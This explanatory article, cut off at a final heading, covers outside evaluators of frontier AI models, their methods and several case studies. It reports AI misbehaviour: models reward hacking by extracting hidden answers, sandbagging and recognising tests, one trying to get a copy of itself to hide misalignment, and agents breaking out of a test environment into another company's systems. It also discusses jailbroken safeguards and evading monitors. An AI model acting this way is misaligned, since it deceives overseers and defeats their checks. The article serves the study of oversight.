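# Outside evaluators and blind spots in frontier AI testing, and how to check claims whose details are unpublished

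## What outside evaluators do, and the claim that they find blind spots

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its evidence that they are safe. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, use outside evaluators alongside their own test teams, and tend to say that this helps catch blind spots. When Google introduced its first Gemini models in December 2023, it said that partners outside the company carried out evaluations "to identify blindspots". In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI listed protection against blind spots as one benefit of outside testing.

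Google did not say who its partners were or what they had found. It said only that they had independently designed a mix of structured evaluations and unstructured red teaming (attempts to provoke a model into failing). It later listed the subject areas, including cyber-security and chemical and biological risks, and said the groups had had access to a model for several weeks, but it still gave no names or results. Google had stated that finding blind spots was an aim, but a reader could not tell whether the partners had found anything or, if they had, whether Google's own staff had missed it.

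An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do or how it behaves under given conditions. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. A blind spot is a capability, failure or flaw in reasoning that the developer's own evaluations do not detect. For example, a model may be able to plan a laboratory procedure that its developer thought beyond it, or the developer's argument that the model is safe may contain an unnoticed mistake. A safeguard is a refusal, filter or monitor meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. A system card is the public document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, risks and tests, and often summarises outsiders' results.

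### Testing the model and testing the argument

Some capability tests, which measure what a model can do, run automatically. In the capture-the-flag tasks described in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, an AI agent has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and software can score the attempt. Other tests need people. In an uplift study, evaluators compare how well participants do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute's lightest tests take a few days and its deepest take several weeks, and the term "external evaluation" could refer to either. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

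A safeguard test measures whether a model's refusals, filters and monitors hold when someone tries to get round them, so it is run with those protections on. Capability tests often require turning them off, because a model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it, and a determined user may find a way to get the answer. The institute therefore counts breaking safeguards among its methods for finding out what a model can do. If an evaluator measures capability with the ordinary protections on, a low score may reflect either a weak model or an effective filter.

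An evaluator can also review the developer's reasoning without testing the model. METR (2026), the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR read the argument along with unpublished material that Anthropic supplied, and judged in the original version of its review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding is about the argument, and the conclusion may still be true. A reader told only that an outsider "found problems" could easily mistake it for a finding about the model.

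### Forms of outside work, and their purposes

OpenAI divides most of its outside work into three forms. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own judgement about a capability. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged independent evaluations covering long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning, offensive cyber-security and scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave the teams early versions of the model. Those working on biology and cyber-security could test it with and without safeguards, and several teams could read its chain of thought, the text a model generates before its answer. That text can reveal sandbagging, which is deliberate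 underperformance in a test, when the answer alone might not.

In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outside evaluators examine its methods and its interpretation of the results. They did this in 2025 for OpenAI's estimate of how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become in malicious hands. OpenAI preferred a review in that case because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skill to run experiments on that scale.

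For expert probing, OpenAI uses subject experts, who may or may not have experience testing AI. For both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it asked a panel of experts to devise biological scenarios and work through them from start to finish with a model trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The experts scored how much the model could help someone like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave usable step-by-step help and where it gave only summaries. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, in which testers attack particular safeguards.

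The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, sorts outside work by purpose instead. The first purpose, confirmation, is to check the developer's own assessment. An outsider may rerun the tests, examine whether they measure the right thing (a hacking exercise might test only puzzle-solving), or check all the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Robustness means examining the same safety claims by different methods, either tests the outsider chooses or deliberate attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation is less about checking claims. The outsider designs tests in a field where the developer lacks expertise, or provides extra staff at a busy time.

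OpenAI's categories fit the Forum's fairly well. A methodology review is a kind of confirmation, an independent evaluation is a robustness check, and expert probing looks most like supplementation. Red teaming fits less well, because the Forum places it under robustness while OpenAI treats it as a separate activity.

The kind of blind spot an outside evaluator can find depends on the purpose of the work. An outsider who reruns a developer's test with the same prompts and scoring may catch a programming error or a biased scoring method. The Forum says that replication often reveals such problems, though it cites no cases. But rerunning a test is a poor way to discover a danger the test never covered, and a team that chooses its own questions is more likely to find one. Supplementation adds expertise that the developer knows it lacks. A developer that hires a virologist because it employs none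 may learn a great deal, but it was already aware of that gap.

### Who the evaluators are

A small number of research organisations do much of this work. METR, a non-profit, specialises in what models can do autonomously, Apollo Research in scheming, and SecureBio, also a non-profit, in biological risks. Transluce develops methods for understanding how AI systems behave. Commercial firms do similar work. The security company Irregular assessed GPT-5, and Anthropic is working on an arrangement for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to do model evaluations and adversarial testing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

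The British and American governments have their own evaluators, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). UK AISI argues that a state body can test systems using national-security information that others lack. It also considers the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

Rival developers can act as outside evaluators too. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests that each had run on the other's models.

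### From the first tests of GPT-4 to researchers inside the companies

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. She had left OpenAI that summer, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. The earliest entry in METR's list of its evaluations is dated 17 March 2023 and covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The group became independent under its present name that December. In March 2024, when METR had 20 employees, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described it as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies.

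Even that partnership was more limited than many people supposed. One critic of the companies complained in 2024 that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, and that other evaluators had little access either. METR's list of published reports has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024, which is consistent with the complaint, though the list would not show unpublished work. The critic also objected to companies treating red teaming as a substitute for evaluation. By a rough estimate, a red-teaming exercise involved several specialists spending about ten hours each with a model, while a proper suite of evaluations took about 10,000 hours to develop. The critic had to issue a correction after overlooking Google's outside testers for Gemini 1.5 Pro, who had the model for several weeks and could turn off its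 safety filters.

Outside testing then became more regular. The AI Security Institute carried out several pre-release tests in roughly its first year, and METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024 and on o1-preview a month later. By September 2026, METR's list had 15 entries, 12 of them marked as partnerships with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which METR tested without any company's involvement.

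In 2026 evaluators began to examine the companies as well as their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is based on a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they use internally. In March METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Neither exercise would make sense as a test of a finished product, because a company may use these models internally long before the public can.

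An incident that summer strengthened the case for this kind of work. During a cyber-security exercise, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development, and that outsiders therefore need the same access as employees. Apollo was by then preparing to do such work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The point about timing holds regardless, because a test of the final version cannot prevent an accident that happens before that version exists.

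In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months working within OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

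OpenAI says it hopes the scheme's assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This time the company has named the partners and outlined their tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that METR will carry out two assessments. The first will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's internal tests may have missed, and METR will have some freedom to decide what to investigate. The second will check whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour. In November the two organisations were still discussing the scope of the second assessment.

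## Why a developer's own tests miss things

A developer's own tests miss things even though its staff have advantages over any outside tester: they trained the model, can run it for as long as the company will pay, and know which settings bring out its best performance. The reasons range from threats nobody thought of to launch dates that leave too little time for testing. Outside evaluators can do more about some of these causes than others.

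### Overlooked threats and missing expertise

Most safety tests start from a guess about how harm might happen. Evaluators map the possible paths to harm, a process the AI Security Institute calls risk modelling. They work out which capabilities matter on each path and then write tests for them. If the developer overlooks a path, no test covers it, and the results don't show the gap.

The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one part of cyber-security to another, so tests in neighbouring areas are a poor substitute. For example, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. OpenAI reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in one attempt out of ten, but could not solve a second range that simulated an industrial control system. A developer that had tried only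 the second range would have underestimated the model.

Developers may also overlook their assumptions about who causes harm, or when. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns of tests that assume a single level of user skill. Tests run just before release can come too late, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. METR's study of agents inside AI companies started from one threat that can arise before release, a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company suit this kind of risk better than an assessment of each model as it comes out. Outside evaluators can add threats that a developer missed, though they have blind spots too.

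A developer can also identify the right threat but write a poor test for it. To test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, whoever writes the test has to know which laboratory steps most people fail at. Otherwise the test may measure general microbiology, and a high or low score will be weak evidence about the weapons risk. Testing safeguards also takes specialist knowledge. A chemist knows several notations for the same compound, and a filter that recognises one may let another through.

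Some of the knowledge needed for testing is secret, which gives government evaluators an advantage, but a private evaluator may be no better placed than the developer. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He said his team would have to buy details of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

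### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. When elicitation is weak, the test can miss a capability the model has, and the developer may take the low score to mean that the capability is absent. The result depends on the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model works), the number of attempts, and the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model may process.

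The token budget alone can make a large difference to a test result. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), performance on UK AISI's cyber ranges improved by up to 59% when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it was still improving at 100 million. OpenAI does not say whether the 59% is a relative increase. If it is, a model that had managed 10 steps of an attack would manage about 16 with the larger budget. Either way, the score at 10 million tokens was well below what the model could do, and the score at 100 million was only a lower bound. OpenAI reports a similar result for GPT-5.5, whose performance kept rising up to the institute's limits of 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges and 50 million on narrower tasks.

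A test that allows only one attempt can also understate the danger, because a real attacker can usually try again. On the institute's expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt and 90.5% with five, although the margins of error (about 16 and 13 points) are wide. Even a one-in-ten success rate may be worrying if each attempt takes little time or money.

A developer can also test the wrong version of a model. UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the other range in three, and warned that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. In the same results, GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in three of ten attempts, where OpenAI had reported one success. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to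 chance.

Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to limit a model. In Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI researchers explain that without a cap on tokens, success rates would be too high for them to calculate time horizons reliably. A fixed cap, like a fixed harness, allows fair comparisons between models, but it is a poor way to measure the most a model can do. A developer that treats a comparison score as the model's maximum can therefore miss what the model could do with fewer limits. An outside evaluator with enough time and computing power can correct this by allowing more tokens per attempt or building a better harness.

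### Faulty scoring

Scoring errors can make a result too low or too high. A task may lack a file that the model needs, or the scoring software may require a detail that the instructions omit, so that a correct solution counts as a failure. In reward hacking, the model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the work that the test was meant to measure. Counting the shortcut as a success overstates the model's ability and hides the cheating, which may be the more important finding.

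METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Before publishing, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacking in the runs, and several people review the suspicious ones.

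OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those, the estimate from the same answers fell to about 6 hours. Relying on the automatic scores alone would have more than doubled the reported horizon.

The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. METR (2026) reports detecting cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them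 out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400).

The three methods differ in what they assume the model could have done without cheating. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and scoring it as a success assumes it could have. Leaving the attempt out assumes neither but discards data, and for Sol it left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it warns on its tracker that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with the current tasks.

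METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. Developers most need reliable scores on hard tasks, because those tasks separate a model that is close to a dangerous capability from one that is not. In principle, a developer's staff can also look for cheating by reading through the runs. But an outside evaluator with its own tasks and scoring rules is less likely to repeat a mistake built into the developer's, and it has no product launch that depends on the result.

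### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, which would hide a dangerous tendency, or do badly on purpose (sandbag), which would hide a capability. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Its *Scheming research*, a list of its findings on each model, also records evidence of sandbagging in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

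Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for the same behaviour under two conditions. In one, the model had access to information that high scores might lead its developer to remove capabilities or block its release, which gave it an incentive to score below 50%. The comparison condition left the incentive out. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly despite the incentive. That score is less reassuring in light of the model's reasoning, which Apollo also read. In 52% of the samples with the incentive, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model treated the exercise as a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), compared with 0% in the comparison condition. In some of those samples, the reasoning used the term "sandbagging/deception eval" for the exercise.

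The contrast suggests that the incentive revealed the test to GPT-5.5, which may have answered honestly for that reason. But nearly half of the samples contained no clear sign of suspicion, and with accuracy at 99.6%, the model must have answered almost all of those correctly too. This is some evidence in the model's favour, though limited, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

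The 52% applies to this one test. Across all of Apollo's samples the figure was 22.1%, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. These percentages come from OpenAI's system card. Apollo's own entry for GPT-5.5 gives only its overall conclusion, that it found no evidence that the model poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming than the comparison models.

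A fall in the number would also be hard to interpret. Forkast, a news site, quotes Apollo's comment on GPT-5.6 Sol that a model which mentions tests less often may be less aware of them, or its awareness may have become harder to detect. Forkast concludes that Sol has learned to keep its awareness internal, citing the fact that it reasoned about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor did at equal reasoning effort. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model can reason about grading more often without concealing anything.

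METR took it as a mildly good sign that Sol's misconduct was fairly easy to see, because OpenAI would probably have noticed anything worse. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported to METR, Sol had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

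Outside evaluators can have the same blind spots. They can build scenarios that differ from the developer's, and they can compare a model's reasoning with its answers, as Apollo did. But the tests that GPT-5.5 recognised came from an outside evaluator. METR thinks a conventional pre-release test cannot establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading its monitors, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

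### Pressure to release

The last cause lies in the company. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that organisational bias and commercial priorities often constrain internal assessments, and that independent reviewers uncover blind spots as a result. The argument is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. Measuring it would be difficult because a company is unlikely to record that it stopped testing to avoid knowing the answer.

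A launch deadline could lead a developer to miss problems. The AI Security Institute begins with quick automated tests and moves on to slower, more expensive ones when the first results look concerning. This saves effort, but if a quick test is wrongly reassuring, nobody runs the slower one. The institute considers it an open question how well its quick tests predict the results of the slower ones. A developer could use the same system, and a launch date would give it a strong reason to accept the first reassuring result.

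Outside evaluators have no product to launch, but they may have to work to the developer's timetable. Some testers told Axios that they used to get weeks with a model before release and now get days. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check for reward hacking. A shorter evaluation could leave too little time for that check, which halved the estimate for GPT-5.4. Evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill for access may also feel commercial pressure.

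### When a second tester makes the same mistakes

How much a second set of tests helps depends on whether the two testers miss different problems. Suppose a developer misses a given problem with probability *p* and an outside evaluator misses it with probability *q*. The chance that both miss it is *pq* if their errors are independent, and higher if they tend to miss the same problems.

The correlation *r* measures this tendency. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The covariance of the two testers' results is then the probability that both miss, minus *pq*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(*p*(1−*p*)) and √(*q*(1−*q*)), gives *r*. Rearranged, this becomes:

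P(both miss) = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1−*p*)*q*(1−*q*))

The table uses *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.3. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real developer or evaluator.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that both miss | Share of the developer's misses that the outsider catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 6% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 24% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 0% |

The outsider misses 30% of problems in every row. If its errors are unrelated to the developer's, it catches 70% of what the developer overlooked, and at a correlation of 0.5 it catches about a quarter. At 0.76, the highest correlation possible with these miss rates, it catches nothing the developer missed. The top row describes an outsider who is strong where the developer is weak, which is roughly what a company hopes for when it hires a virologist. A less accurate tester can be the better choice. If an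 outsider misses half of all problems but its errors are unrelated to the developer's, the chance that both miss a problem is 10%, compared with 15% for the more accurate outsider at a correlation of 0.5.

Testers who work separately can still miss the same problems, because some problems are hard for everyone to find. Evaluation awareness probably has this effect, since a model that hides a behaviour whenever it suspects it is being tested could mislead both the developer and the outside evaluator. Sharing methods can make shared errors more likely. OpenAI gives evaluators advice on elicitation and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. For the work on Sol, it gave METR a guide to setting up the Codex harness. If that harness lacks something the model needs for a particular task, everyone who relies on it will get the same low score.

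Outside evaluators can also inherit a developer's threat model. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it used malicious queries that OpenAI had provided. It got the model to produce forbidden content for every query, so it found a serious weakness even with a borrowed list. But this part of the test would still have left out any kind of request that OpenAI had not thought to include.

However, insiders know their systems better than anyone, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and an outsider who refuses their help may run a worse test. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 performed better when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information during a long task. An independent evaluator who did not know this could easily leave compaction out and report that the model was less capable than it is.

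The developer's advice lowers *q* but may raise *r*. Suppose that an outsider working alone misses half of all problems, with errors unrelated to the developer's, and that advice cuts its miss rate to 30%. With *p* still at 0.2, the advice reduces the chance of a double miss only if the correlation stays below about 0.22. These numbers are again illustrative, and nobody can calculate the real ones before a test. But an evaluator can often avoid choosing between advice and independence by running the developer's set-up first and then its own. OpenAI's request allows this, since it describes Codex as a "common floor". Information from the developer can even lower the correlation, if the outsider uses a list of known weaknesses to avoid spending time on them.

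An outside evaluator has a harder time staying independent when its own test fails. METR decided it could not rely on any of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it judged the model using the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

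## What outside evaluators have found that developers had not

When an outside evaluator reports a problem, the developer may already have known about it. A finding is good evidence of a blind spot only if four things are true:

1. The developer had looked for the problem, or should have.
2. The developer had not found it.
3. The outside evaluator did find it.
4. Something changed as a result.

The words "should have" matter because some of the worst gaps may be threats that no internal test covered. Requiring a change is more debatable, because a developer can ignore a sound finding. But a company that rebuilds a filter or reruns an experiment has spent time and money on the finding, which suggests its staff thought the problem was real and had not already dealt with it.

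The evaluator can confirm what it found, and outsiders can sometimes see what changed. But only the developer's staff know what they had already found, and they seldom publish it. A company's admission that it missed something is some evidence that it did, because the admission is embarrassing. However, a company that wants credit for inviting outsiders also benefits from saying they were useful.

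### Gaps in OpenAI's worst-case experiments

The 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments is unusually well documented, because the developer and an evaluator each published an account. Anyone can download gpt-oss and train it further, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*. They trained the model on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing, and on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Even then it did worse than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" capability level in both fields under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

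METR (2025) and other reviewers saw an early draft of the paper with preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini. They also received a description of the training data and transcripts of the tests, then met OpenAI's researchers. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI required each recommendation to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the experiments assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then released the result for others to build on.

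Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test could determine whether OpenAI rated the model High. METR asked for more checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

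METR also recommended training gpt-oss on material closer to ProtocolQA, since a model that has never practised a task may do worse at it than it would after an attacker trained it. OpenAI added a set of protocols to the training data in which o3 had inserted mistakes. Correcting the test should lower scores and adding relevant training should raise them, but METR does not give the net effect. OpenAI improved its measurement, but readers can't tell whether its first estimate was too high or too low.

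Three more of METR's urgent recommendations concerned elicitation. METR asked OpenAI to show how scores changed when the model could use more computing power to answer, to state what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and to separate refusals from inability. METR counts all three as carried out, although OpenAI showed the effect of extra computing power for only one test.

METR's sixth urgent recommendation was that OpenAI state clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence together. When METR raised the point again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", fixed in advance, for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what they were, how it had chosen them or how the registration worked. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model better but could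 not check how OpenAI used the measurements to decide the rating.

OpenAI stated in the model card for gpt-oss that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, possibly because METR counts the request for clear criteria as partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. It did not adopt METR's one suggestion for a safeguard, which METR had considered low priority. OpenAI lists the recommendations it turned down in an appendix to the model card, and says it gave reasons.

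Both organisations say the review changed the experiments. OpenAI says the reviewers pointed out "decision-relevant gaps" and that their feedback altered the final fine-tuning process. But the reviewers were reading a draft, and OpenAI's researchers might have noticed some of the gaps themselves before finishing it. The best evidence would be a comparison between the draft and the published paper. METR's account originally referred to differences between the two regarding criteria, but METR removed the reference because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

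### Weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards

A successful attack on a safeguard is easier to interpret than a capability score, because the safeguard failed to block something it should have. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI said that Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing its protections against biological misuse since May of that year, including those on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI, some led to engineering fixes, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to further train its classifiers, the models that detect forbidden content.

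OpenAI had certainly looked for such weaknesses, since it built the safeguards to prevent this kind of misuse. It made fixes after receiving the reports, which suggests that it had missed at least some of the problems or had not realised how serious they were. This is probably the clearest blind spot of the five cases, although the evidence comes mainly from OpenAI.

The number of reports is hard to interpret because a single report may describe several weaknesses or duplicate another report. A dozen serious flaws found in a week of testing would also be much more worrying than a dozen minor ones found over four months. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the methods secret, because a working description of an attack could help someone repeat it.

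A long list of fixes does not show that few weaknesses remain. The institute later got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with every malicious query it tried. This shows that OpenAI could repair one set of protections thoroughly and still release another with serious weaknesses. It does not show that the biological fixes failed, because these were different safeguards on a different model.

A reader could easily overlook this case because OpenAI's November 2025 overview of external testing mentions the institute only in passing and gives none of its findings.

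### Rivals testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models that the other had already released, and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models for the other's testers.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models or o3 to cooperate with simulated users who asked for harmful help. It also found some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in nearly every model from both companies. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes.

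OpenAI already knew about the sycophancy. In April 2025, months before Anthropic published its results, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Anthropic's result was useful confirmation from a competitor, but it did not reveal a blind spot. OpenAI's test of refusals measured how Anthropic had balanced accuracy against usefulness, which does not in itself show a fault. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure makes fewer false statements but is less useful, and two companies can reasonably prefer different balances.

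The willingness to help with misuse is the most likely of these findings to have been new to OpenAI, at least in its extent. When the results came out, OpenAI pointed to GPT-5 as an improvement on misuse and sycophancy. But it had released GPT-5 about three weeks earlier and may have planned the improvements before Anthropic ran its tests. Outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic added without a record of what OpenAI's own tests had found.

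A rival developer has one advantage over most outside evaluators, a large set of tests built by people who train such models. But it usually has more experience with its own models than with anyone else's, so a low score for another company's model may partly reflect an unfamiliar set-up. Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

### An untested premise in Google DeepMind's safety case

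Outsiders can sometimes find a flaw without any access to the model. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six examined it, each working about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified what the main claim was meant to cover before the project began, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

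DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, it said, a model would need two abilities. It would need stealth (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) at the level of the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked sufficient ability in at least one of these. In symbols, where *H* stands for the ability to cause severe harm in this way, *S* for stealth and *A* for situational awareness:

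*H* → (*S* and *A*)

not *S*, or not *A*

therefore not *H*

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind's experiments all concern the second premise, so improving them cannot help if the first is false.

Barrett and colleagues disputed the first premise with examples of severe harm that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change got through ordinary controls. The reviewers concluded that access to an important system may matter more than exceptional skill at hiding.

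Although both examples were accidents, they are relevant to a scheming AI because they show how much damage one change can do before anyone reacts, and a scheming AI could choose its change deliberately. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold. The CrowdStrike failure meets it, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that such harm is impossible.

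The reviewers also checked DeepMind's evidence for its premise that people under its default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had labelled this evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short paragraph based on an analogy with human employees, with no formal threat model or worked examples. They thought the work cited on situational awareness showed only that it comes in degrees and matters for safety, and did not establish a minimum level below which a model is safe.

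Some of the reviewers' other objections concern missing information. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. DeepMind may have settled all of these questions internally, in which case only the publication is incomplete. Less important are the objections that the safety case departs from the format the reviewers' method prescribes. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped to develop that method, so he has some interest in showing that it works.

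The weak support for the first premise is more serious, because DeepMind chose to publish the argument and the premise is central to it. Any reader can check the reviewers' objection against the text, so this finding depends less on trust than most. There is much less evidence that anything changed as a result. Barrett and colleagues describe their contact with DeepMind but mention no revision of the safety case. They do praise the company for acknowledging some of the ways its argument could fail and for setting it out more openly than most developers do, which gave them much more to criticise than a conclusion alone would have.

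### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

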